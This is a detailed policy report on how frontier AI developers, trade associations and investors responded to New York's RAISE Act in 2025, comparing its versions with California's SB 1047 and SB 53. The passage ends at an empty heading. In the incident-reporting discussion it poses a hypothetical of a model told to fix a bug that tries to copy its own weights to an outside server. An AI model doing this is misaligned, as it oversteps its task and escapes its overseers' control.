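# Frontier AI companies' positions on New York's RAISE Act during its 2025 passage

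## What the bill texts show: the RAISE Act beside SB 1047 and SB 53

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. As passed in June, the act required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, keep records of their tests and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

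Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems of the time, had the most at stake, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They and the trade associations that lobby for them had about six months between the bill's passage and its signature to press their views. Many of their arguments were claims about what the bill required and whom it covered. Readers can check those claims against the bill's text, but they can't learn from it what a company wanted or which company asked for which change.

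### From first draft to the governor's desk

Bores holds a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years at the data-analytics company Palantir. In Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said he acted because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He gave the leading companies an early draft about a year before that interview and a second draft in December 2024. He recalled that some groups engaged in detail and others chose not to comment.

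Gounardes introduced the Senate bill, S.6953, on March 27, 2025. New York gives each amended version of a bill, called a print, its own letter. Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a log of official actions on the bill, dates print A to June 3 and print B to June 9. Both houses passed print B on June 12, and this June text was the version available to the companies for the rest of the year.

The bill then sat for 180 days before the legislature delivered it to the governor on December 9. New York's legislature need not send a bill to the governor as soon as it passes, and the governor's deadline runs only from delivery. In July, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that Hochul's decision could take until the end of the year. In the meantime, a New York governor can negotiate changes in exchange for signing the bill, and the legislature passes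 them afterwards as a "chapter amendment". A company that disliked one clause could therefore seek changes to that clause instead of accepting the whole bill or asking for a veto.

### Whom the June text covered

The passed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposes its duties on any "large developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for its frontier models.

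A model qualifies as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also qualifies if it was trained on such a model's outputs to gain similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation, and the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

"Compute cost" here covers only the final training run, at average published cloud prices in the United States when training began, as the developer reasonably assesses them. It excludes salaries, data, failed runs and earlier experiments.

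Some numbers show how the rule works:

- A startup with no product and no revenue completes one run of more than 10^26 operations for $120 million. It has trained a frontier model and its total exceeds $100 million, so the act covers it.
- A company distils a single model from someone else's frontier model for $8 million. The result is a frontier model, but the company's total is only $8 million, so the act does not cover it. Twelve such models cost $96 million and change nothing. The thirteenth brings the total to $104 million and the company becomes a large developer.
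- A company does two very large runs at $95 million each. Neither model reaches the $100 million line, so neither is a frontier model and neither counts towards the total. The company has spent $190 million and owes nothing under the act.

One possible example of such a startup is Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which Transformer named as a developer believed to be doing large training runs without revenue. But a firm of any size that builds its product on a model rented from OpenAI or Google has no duties, because it hasn't trained a frontier model, and this matters when judging trade associations' warnings about startups.

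The act exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research. It covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, though any widely sold model would presumably meet that condition.

### What a large developer had to do

Nearly every duty in the RAISE Act depends on the definition of "critical harm". The term means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The bill is not aimed at biased hiring tools, deepfakes or ordinary fraud.

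Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, and cybersecurity strong enough to make a difference against sophisticated attackers. It also had to detail the testing procedure, including checks for whether the model could escape the developer's control or help create another dangerous model, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

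The developer then publishes the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, public safety, privacy and legally confidential information. It also sends a copy to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, both can see a version with only the redactions federal law requires.

The RAISE Act requires developers to record test results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it does not require them to publish the results. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) said companies would have to publish "safety and security protocols and risk evaluations". The part about risk evaluations goes further than the bill's text.

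The requirements so far are mostly paperwork, but two further clauses are stricter. The developer must put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk, and it must not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of ...". The deployment ban does not mention the company's own tests, so a developer whose model passed them could still be in breach if the tests were poor and the risk was real. This makes the ban broader than Transformer's description of it as a rule against releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. The ban also extends beyond public release, since "deploy" includes a company's own use of the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

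The June text does not define "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that, as with many laws, much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable". New York's legislature could still have given more guidance. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that much of RAISE draws on, listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its protocol compared with those of similar developers.

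Developers must report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Besides actual critical harm, incidents include a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. These four events count only if they give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a stolen password would not normally qualify. The report needs only a date, the reason the event qualifies, and a plain description, so the hard part for a company is deciding within three days whether the event meets the test.

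Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. A first violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million and any later one up to $30 million, and a court can also order the company to comply. There is no minimum penalty, and the amount is "determined based on severity of the violation", which is relevant to the complaint about fines that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made in June. But the maximum is the same for a late document as for a reckless release, and the act gives companies no right to cure, which would let them fix a fault before facing a penalty.

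### What changed between June 3 and June 9

Print A was a considerably tougher bill. The New York State Senate page labeled "original" shows print A, even though that print was itself an amended version. Anyone quoting the RAISE Act from that page is quoting provisions that neither house voted on.

Under print A, a large developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, including any violations found. A whistleblower section barred companies from silencing or punishing employees, contractors, or unpaid advisers who told the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. A company training its first qualifying model needed a basic protocol before training began. Contract terms that shifted the developer's liability onto its customers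 were void, and courts could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid penalties.

The sponsors removed all of that six days later and also narrowed the rules on causation. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to help build a biological weapon. Under print A, the harm counted as the developer's if the developer's activities had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. Under print B, it counted only if those activities were a substantial factor, the attackers' conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Foreseeability is the hardest condition to meet, since releasing a model may raise the odds of an attack without making one probable. Because the protocol, the deployment ban and the incident reports all depend on the definition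 of critical harm, this edit narrows each of them slightly.

Most of the smaller edits also narrowed the bill. "Limited" human intervention became "no meaningful" human intervention, compute cost now counted only the final training run, and distilled models costing $5 million or less were no longer covered. But Print B strengthened the bill in a couple of places by sending incident reports directly to the attorney general and making an actual critical harm reportable in its own right.

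Print A already set the penalty ceilings at $10 million and $30 million, and print B added the link to severity. The bigger change in penalties was the earlier move from percentages to fixed sums. The bill as the New York State Assembly first received it capped penalties at 5 percent of a developer's total compute cost for a first violation and 15 percent after that. The two sets of ceilings are equal for a developer that had spent $200 million on compute. For one that had spent $1 billion, the original ceilings would have been $50 million and $150 million, so the change helped the largest companies most.

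None of the prints records who asked for these changes. Bores had consulted companies, but an edit that suits a company is weak evidence that the company requested it. The dates do show which version of the bill a given statement can be about. Criticism of the audit was accurate on June 3 but out of date by June 9. Even the Assembly's press release of June 13 still mentioned third-party review, which was not in the bill the Assembly had just passed.

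### The two California bills

Companies usually discussed RAISE by comparing it with two California bills to regulate the same models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the California Legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), became law on September 29, 2025.

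| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, June text | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or a fine-tuned version using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or distillation above $5 million; developer's total above $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
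| Harm defined | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crime; comparable grave harms | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or autonomous crime | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control |
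| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deployment ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk | Yes, for unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | None | Protection for employees who handle safety risks |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; damages also possible | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, by severity | Up to $1 million per violation, by severity |

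RAISE is clearly based on SB 1047. The compute threshold, the list of reportable incidents and the 72-hour deadline are nearly identical, and print A shared the audit and liability clauses almost word for word. By June 12, though, New York had dropped much of what made the California bill burdensome. RAISE had no shutdown requirement, no duties before training, no rules for operators of large computing clusters and no new state board.

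The penalties are harder to rank. For a $120 million model, SB 1047 allowed up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for later ones, slightly more than New York's ceilings. For a $500 million model, it allowed up to $50 million and $150 million, far more. But SB 1047's penalties applied only where a violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, while New York's could apply to any breach of the developer's duties.

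RAISE was stricter than SB 53 on the most important point. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risk and follow that plan, while New York required the plan to contain protections that would work if carried out, and prohibited deployment where the risk was unreasonable. The bills also differ in how they treat the startup with the $120 million training run and no revenue. RAISE imposed every duty in the act on it. SB 53 requires it to publish a short report on each model and to report serious incidents, but does not subject it to the civil penalty clause, which covers only developers above the revenue threshold.

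SB 53 is stricter than RAISE in other respects. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. A company that called RAISE "stricter than California" was right about the deployment ban and the fines, but not about these provisions.

In June, however, no company could have made that comparison. SB 53 had passed the California Senate on May 28 (Open States, 2025), but MultiState describes it at that stage as largely a whistleblower bill. The safety protocols and incident reports came in July. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, dates Wiener's announcement of the expansion to July 9, and Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported the plan the same day.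 The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out the new duties as amended on July 8, though its subject line still mentions only foundation models, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. When the companies first reacted to RAISE, the California bill they could compare it with was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier.

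The July committee amendments to SB 53 added outside audits starting in 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection returned to the bill on September 11, its analysis listed later changes made "to address opposition concerns", which removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that asked New York to follow California's example in July was therefore pointing to a stricter version of SB 53 than a company that asked in October.

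## What the companies said in their own names

Anthropic appears to have been the only one of the four companies to criticise the June text publicly in any detail while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with it. Its co-founder Jack Clark posted a thread about the bill on X on June 13, 2025, the day after it passed. Public statements like this show which arguments a company will put its name to, but not what its lobbyists asked for in private or which complaint mattered most to them.

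Clark wrote in a thread that Anthropic had taken no position on the RAISE Act, but had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns despite improvements. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported those concerns alongside two trade associations' calls for a veto, which Clark did not ask for. Bores replied publicly that he was surprised the thread left out the safety threats Anthropic had so often called urgent, and he called a fair amount of it "misleading and/or inflammatory".

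### Clark's four objections

Clark's first complaint was that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply. The only one he named was "safety incident". Bores didn't address this complaint in his reply.

The June text defines some terms more clearly than others. A company can work out whether a training run passed 10^26 operations and $100 million, using its own cost estimate. The blogger thezvi, a strong supporter of the bill, called the definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope" in *RTFB*, his clause-by-clause reading. But a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it has "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and the act has no test of similarity. Suppose a developer spends $6 million distilling a small model that matches its flagship at programming but falls well short in biology. The developer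 could not tell from the text whether the small model is a frontier model. The act also requires the safety plan to reduce risk "appropriately" and bases the deployment ban on what is "unreasonable", but defines neither word.

So Clark had a point about clarity, but his request for it conflicts with his statement that state laws should not be overly prescriptive. A legislature can make "appropriately reduce the risk" clearer by listing the tests and safeguards it expects, which is the sort of rule Clark wanted states to avoid.

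His second complaint was that it was "not clear" whether a company would get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action. The bill's text gives companies no right to do so. It says the attorney general "may" sue, so the office could send a warning letter first but doesn't have to.

Bores did not dispute this but defended the omission, arguing that a right to cure would make enforcement by the attorney general "effectively toothless" and could make it uneven. A company could publish a thin plan, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and fix it without penalty if the attorney general objected. The argument is stronger still for the deployment ban, since a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after releasing them to the public, but it is weaker for honest mistakes in a document. New York could have given companies 30 days to repair a written plan and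 no grace period for anything else. That would have met Clark's complaint without weakening enforcement much, but Bores did not address the option in his reply.

The third objection concerned incident reports. Clark called the definition of a safety incident extremely broad and the 72-hour deadline very short. He predicted that companies would file needless reports, which would distract them from serious problems. Bores answered that financial firms already report cyber incidents on the same timeline, and that the bill required only a short initial report.

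Clark's description fits the list of events better than it fits the whole definition. AI models often do things their users didn't ask for. If a coding model deletes the wrong folder, that is arguably "behavior other than at the request of a user", but it is hardly evidence that mass deaths have become more likely, and without such evidence the company has nothing to report. A harder case is one where engineers find on a Monday morning that a model told to fix a bug also tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, but a security control stopped it. If they already know enough to reasonably believe that this shows an increased risk of critical harm, the report is due by Thursday morning. If they don't know enough yet, the reporting period hasn't started.

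thezvi argued that the report could be two sentences long, and offered a sample: someone gained unauthorised access to the model, and the company is now more worried about unauthorised access in future. The length is about right, but that sample probably wouldn't satisfy the act, because the company has to explain why the event points to a greater risk of critical harm. That judgment is the real work, and it weakens Bores's comparison with banks, which have had much longer to learn what a reportable breach looks like.

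Clark's prediction of over-reporting is also plausible. A missed report could cost up to $10 million and an unnecessary one would cost nothing, so a careful lawyer would report when in doubt. But because the reports are so short, much of the burden would fall on the state officials who read them.

Clark's last objection, which drew the most anger, was that the state could apparently impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations". He wrote that "this represents a real risk to smaller companies".

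Bores said that courts typically reserve maximum penalties for severe violations and that suggesting otherwise was scaremongering. The act's text supports him more strongly than usual court practice does, because it directs the court to base the fine on the severity of the violation. But Bores was addressing maximum fines, while Clark had written about multi-million-dollar ones. A $2 million fine for a late document would fit Clark's description and still be well below the maximum. The act permits such a fine, though a court that followed the severity rule would have trouble justifying it.

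### Who the "smaller companies" could be

Bores replied that RAISE covered only companies spending over $100 million on compute for final training runs, "a very small, highly-resourced group". He added that an army of lobbyists was presenting the bill as a burden on startups and that Clark's language perpetuated that falsehood.

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who later published a long critique of Anthropic's leadership, went further and said that Clark had lied. He argues that the $100 million threshold excludes every smaller company, and that Clark would have known this.

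The bill's text supports the first half of that argument for any ordinary meaning of "smaller companies". A startup that rents its model has no duties under the bill. A firm that has spent little on compute can become subject to it in only one way, which neither man mentioned. Under the June text on the New York State Senate site, a company that buys the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model becomes the large developer in the seller's place. A small firm could in theory take on every duty by buying a failed laboratory's model, but that would be an unusual purchase.

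On a more favourable reading of Clark's words, "smaller" may have meant smaller than Google or OpenAI. The act does cover a startup with no revenue and a $120 million training run, and a $10 million fine would equal about 8 percent of the cost of that run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October. The same fine would equal about half a day of that revenue. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had supported the $500 million revenue exemption in California's SB 53 to protect startups, and had proposed an early version of it. RAISE had no revenue test in June, so a company that wanted one could sincerely have thought the bill was hard on developers without revenue.

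If Clark meant that, he left out what readers needed to understand it. Trade groups were telling New Yorkers at the time that the bill threatened thousands of startups, and a reader who didn't know about the threshold would have taken Clark's sentence as support for that claim. Samin is probably right that Clark knew the threshold, since Anthropic had commented on the bill. But Clark could have known it and still used "smaller" in the relative sense, so the charge of lying depends on his intention, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. The evidence establishes only that the sentence was misleading. Neither Clark nor Anthropic appears to have answered Samin's accusation publicly.

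### Anthropic's record on other bills

Anthropic had raised several of Clark's complaints in 2024, when it told California lawmakers that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to set standards for safety plans and sue companies that fell short, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". It asked lawmakers to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and to give companies more time to report incidents. By Samin's count, lawmakers met five of Anthropic's requests in full and three in part, and refused only the one about reporting time. Anthropic then acknowledged that the amended bill had benefits, including requiring companies to have a safety plan and be honest with the public about it, but did not formally support the bill.

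This history helps explain the complaint about fines. The final SB 1047 tied civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, much as Anthropic had asked. RAISE had no such limit, so from Anthropic's perspective New York was reopening an argument the company had largely won in California.

Anthropic preferred a federal transparency law, but it did not want Congress to override state laws before passing one. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Amodei wrote a New York Times op-ed in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and in October Amodei explained that it would have blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". In his thread, Clark similarly said that Anthropic would keep engaging with state bills in the absence of federal action, and that those bills should focus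 narrowly on transparency.

In September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. The company listed the 15-day deadline for incident reports, the whistleblower protections and the monetary penalties among the things the bill would achieve, and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. It did not mention a right to cure.

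The endorsement helps clarify Clark's objections. Anthropic could accept fines for breaking a transparency law, at least when they were capped at $1 million and applied only to companies with high revenue. It could also accept a duty to report incidents with a longer deadline. Anthropic wanted later laws to require more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and RAISE already required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail. Unlike SB 53, RAISE set a standard that the plan itself had to meet and banned deployment at unreasonable risk. Anthropic had fought such a standard in California in 2024. None of Clark's four objections mentioned the ban, although it was the strictest clause in the bill, so his thread doesn't show whether Anthropic objected to it.

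Bores's account suggests that the large developers had not refused to talk to him. He told Transformer in October that groups that had given no feedback on his 2024 drafts were now among the loudest of those spending money to kill the bill, and singled out venture capital groups in California. He didn't say which companies had commented on the drafts, though Clark's mention of feedback suggests that Anthropic was among them.

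### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when TechCrunch asked them about the bill in June. Google and Meta do not seem to have commented on RAISE in their own names after that. Transformer relayed a Financial Times report that lobbyists for both companies were pushing for the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Because a moratorium could have blocked RAISE along with many other laws, the report is evidence that Google and Meta disliked state regulation in general, but it does not show what they thought of this bill's terms.

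OpenAI set out its view of state laws in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that did not mention New York. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), on August 11. He proposed that California treat frontier developers as compliant with its state requirements if they had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The code is voluntary and helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, and the center tests models for national security risks. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with the center.

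Under a rule like that in New York, OpenAI would have counted as compliant with RAISE from the day it signed, whatever its safety plan contained, and the attorney general would have had little left to enforce. Lehane's wording required only that a company sign, with no separate check on whether it kept its promises. The federal route was even looser, because a company can negotiate the terms of such an agreement.

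Lehane argued that state rules that duplicate or contradict other frameworks would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. He said smaller developers should be exempt from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily. He also argued that the federal center and the European framework could support reviews that a state "simply cannot do", such as tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This last argument is a good one against a state testing models itself, but it has little force against the June text, under which developers would do the testing, publish their plans, keep records and report incidents. The complaint about duplication is stronger, because a company under both regimes would have had to satisfy two regulators with two sets of definitions, even if most of the safety work was the same.

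The bill's sponsors used the same facts to argue for RAISE. On August 21, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, pointed out that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and dozens of other developers had chosen to follow the European code. They said this proved it was "always a lie" to call safeguards like RAISE's impossible. The code is good evidence that large developers could do this kind of work, and Lehane had written that it contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. But OpenAI was citing its signature as a reason for states to ask for nothing further, so the code is poor evidence that any of these developers wanted New York to add its own version.

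The sponsors had done something similar three weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the company seriously. In a July 31 statement, Gounardes and Bores (2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*) said that Altman was right and that he and other AI leaders were "making the case for us". Altman's warning supports their view that the danger was real, but he had not endorsed RAISE, and someone who fears AI-made bioweapons can still think that the federal government should deal with them instead of New York. The sponsors' headline, which began "Sam Altman is Right—We Must Pass the RAISE Act", could easily have misled readers about his position.

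### Support in December

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it on December 19. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the companies told The New York Times similar laws in two large state economies were good for AI policy overall. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said a single national standard was still the best approach, but called the pairing of New York with California "a big step in the right direction".

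The law they were praising differed from the bill Clark had criticised. Hochul and lawmakers had agreed on a rewrite that closely followed California's law, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article that the June text would have created. The new version addressed Clark's point about smaller companies by covering only those with more than $500 million in revenue. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it kept the 72-hour deadline, as Andrews reported. Anthropic welcomed the law even though Clark had called that deadline too short, which suggests that the deadline had never been decisive for the company.

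A company risks little by praising a bill on the day a governor signs it, because the praise can no longer affect the outcome. The December statements therefore don't show that either company had supported RAISE since the summer. Anthropic kept to its new position afterwards. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, an article critical of his policy proposals, reports that Amodei named SB 53 and RAISE as examples of the transparency laws governments should start with.

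### Illinois and the return of the audit

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a stricter state law, Illinois's SB 315. It has much the same transparency rules as the California and New York laws, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. As in the final New York law, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that both companies had endorsed the bill by the time it passed the Illinois House unanimously in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

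New York's sponsors had cut a similar audit requirement from RAISE before either house voted. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, instead describes it as a requirement that New York passed and then dropped after months of negotiation.

Anthropic's history makes it doubtful that both OpenAI and Anthropic would have accepted the audit in New York, as their positions in Illinois might suggest. Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that the law should require regular testing and auditing of models during training. A year later, by Samin's account, Anthropic argued against letting California audit whether companies followed their own safety plans. The company's view of audits had changed before and may have changed again by 2026.

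The Illinois audit was also easier for developers to accept than an immediate one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the requirement begins on January 1, 2028, that auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the result. The Daily Herald reported that at a committee hearing on May 20, the trade association TechNet objected that Illinois would be asking private auditors for "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Anthropic had made much the same argument about immature standards against SB 1047 two years earlier. Later amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by specifying who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how it would protect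 proprietary information.

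## What trade associations and investors argued in writing

Google and Meta kept quiet about the RAISE Act in their own names, but both belonged to trade associations that opposed it in writing. Venture capital investors also wrote to lawmakers. These letters are good evidence of the case against the bill and of how carefully its opponents had read it, but weaker evidence of what any single company wanted, because an association writes for all its members.

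### The letters and the prints they addressed

R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter to legislative leaders, dated May 12, with nine signatories. Eight are organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The ninth is Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist who signed as an individual. On May 29 a group of venture capitalists sent the letter reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). It has 31 signatories, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. Both letters addressed the original version of the bill, the only one that existed at the time.

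The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors that includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sent lawmakers a memo opposing RAISE and two other AI bills. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported the memo while the legislature was still considering the bills. The network's campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, and the Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) both refer to the Assembly's copy of print A. The memorandum is dated June 9, the day print B replaced it.

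A day later the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source AI developers, wrote to the legislature. It didn't say which print of the bill it meant, but it objected to a test of whether developers could "reasonably foresee and prevent" harmful uses, and only print B had such a test.

After the bill passed, CCIA (2025) asked Governor Hochul on June 17 to veto "S 6953", again omitting the print letter. Hedger (2025) made the same request for NetChoice that day in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. The Chamber of Progress also called for a veto. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group for the city's technology companies, criticised the bill on June 18 but did not explicitly ask for a veto.

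### What membership shows

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as members of the Chamber of Progress. Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* lists Meta, IBM and Oracle as members of the AI Alliance. Neither article mentions OpenAI or Anthropic as a member, but both give only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that the two companies were not members.

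A company's membership in a group that lobbied against RAISE doesn't show that the company approved the group's letter or saw it in advance. Meta's membership in the AI Alliance is somewhat more informative than Google's in the Chamber of Progress, because the AI Alliance was defending the release of open models, and Meta released its Llama models that way. The Chamber of Progress wrote mostly about startups, and Google is not one.

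Andreessen Horowitz's position is much clearer. Its partner Anjney Midha publicly attacked the bill, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*. Transformer reported that Bores said publicly that the firm's representatives were calling New York members of Congress to get them to speak out against RAISE. The firm belonged to both the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, so their letters are not independent evidence of how widely the industry opposed the bill.

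### Liability for other people's misuse

Several letters objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. R Street and its co-signatories compared this to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road. Hedger added that nobody holds a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter in its word processor.

The word processor comparison fails under every print, because a fraudulent letter comes nowhere near the definition of critical harm.

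The car comparison is closer, but it also supports the bill. A car maker can be liable for brakes that fail, though not for every crash. The June text's foreseeability test similarly excludes misuse that the developer had no reason to expect. Hedger listed "reasonably foreseeable" misuse among the things developers would have to predict, but in print B those words limit a developer's responsibility. The AI Alliance called the idea untested. Courts have long used foreseeability in negligence cases, though they had little experience applying it to a model that anyone can download and alter.

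The associations were right that developers would have to think about misuse in advance, because the safety plan had to describe tests for whether people could misuse or modify the model in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. But the penalty was a state fine for breaking the developer's own duties, and the act gave victims no new right to compensation. The associations' complaint had been stronger in May, before the sponsors narrowed the rules on causation.

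### CCIA and the missing clause

CCIA wrote that RAISE would "eliminate the legal protections that developers currently use" to manage the risk of misuse, and would ban standard safeguards. Print B would do neither. The original print and print A did contain a clause that roughly fits CCIA's description. It voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability for violating the act or shifted it onto customers in return for access.

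An association worried about open models had reason to dislike that clause, since open-source licences usually disclaim liability. But the clause affected those disclaimers only for liability from violating the RAISE Act.

The sponsors removed the clause on June 9, eight days before CCIA's statement. Print B also added a provision that the act created no right for private parties to sue, and another that preserved a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. CCIA's warning about lawsuits over things developers "did not cause or intend" therefore also fits the earlier prints better.

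Even if CCIA meant only that a licence would not protect a developer from the attorney general, print B took no protection away, because a contract between a developer and its users doesn't bind the state. CCIA probably used an old print or recycled an old draft. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act* noticed that the Senate's website made this an easy mistake. CCIA was asking the governor to veto the bill partly because of a clause that was no longer in it, though the mistake may have been innocent.

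Other opponents made fewer errors of this kind after June 9. Hedger and the AI Alliance did not complain about audits, which print B had dropped. But the American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a page urging Hochul to veto the bill, lists "external review" among the possible burdens. That sounds like the deleted audit requirement, though it could refer to state officials reading a company's safety plan.

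The May signatories also misread the version of the bill they were responding to. They wrote that fines would depend partly on a company's headcount, but the only per-employee penalty was up to $10,000, payable to a whistleblower whom the company had silenced or punished. They also warned that the bill might require approval before a model's release, which no version did.

Some of their other complaints were accurate, and the sponsors addressed several of them. The R Street letter objected to yearly audits and to fines based on spending on compute. The investors asked lawmakers to reconsider the audit and liability provisions. By June 9 the sponsors had changed all of these provisions. The letters may have influenced the changes, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, which had all signed the May letter, still asked for a veto, so those provisions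 were probably not their only reason for opposing the bill.

The Chamber also called the bill "rushed". Transformer disputed this, having first covered the bill in January. The complaint is fairer when applied to the final wording, which appeared only three days before both houses voted.

### The burden on startups

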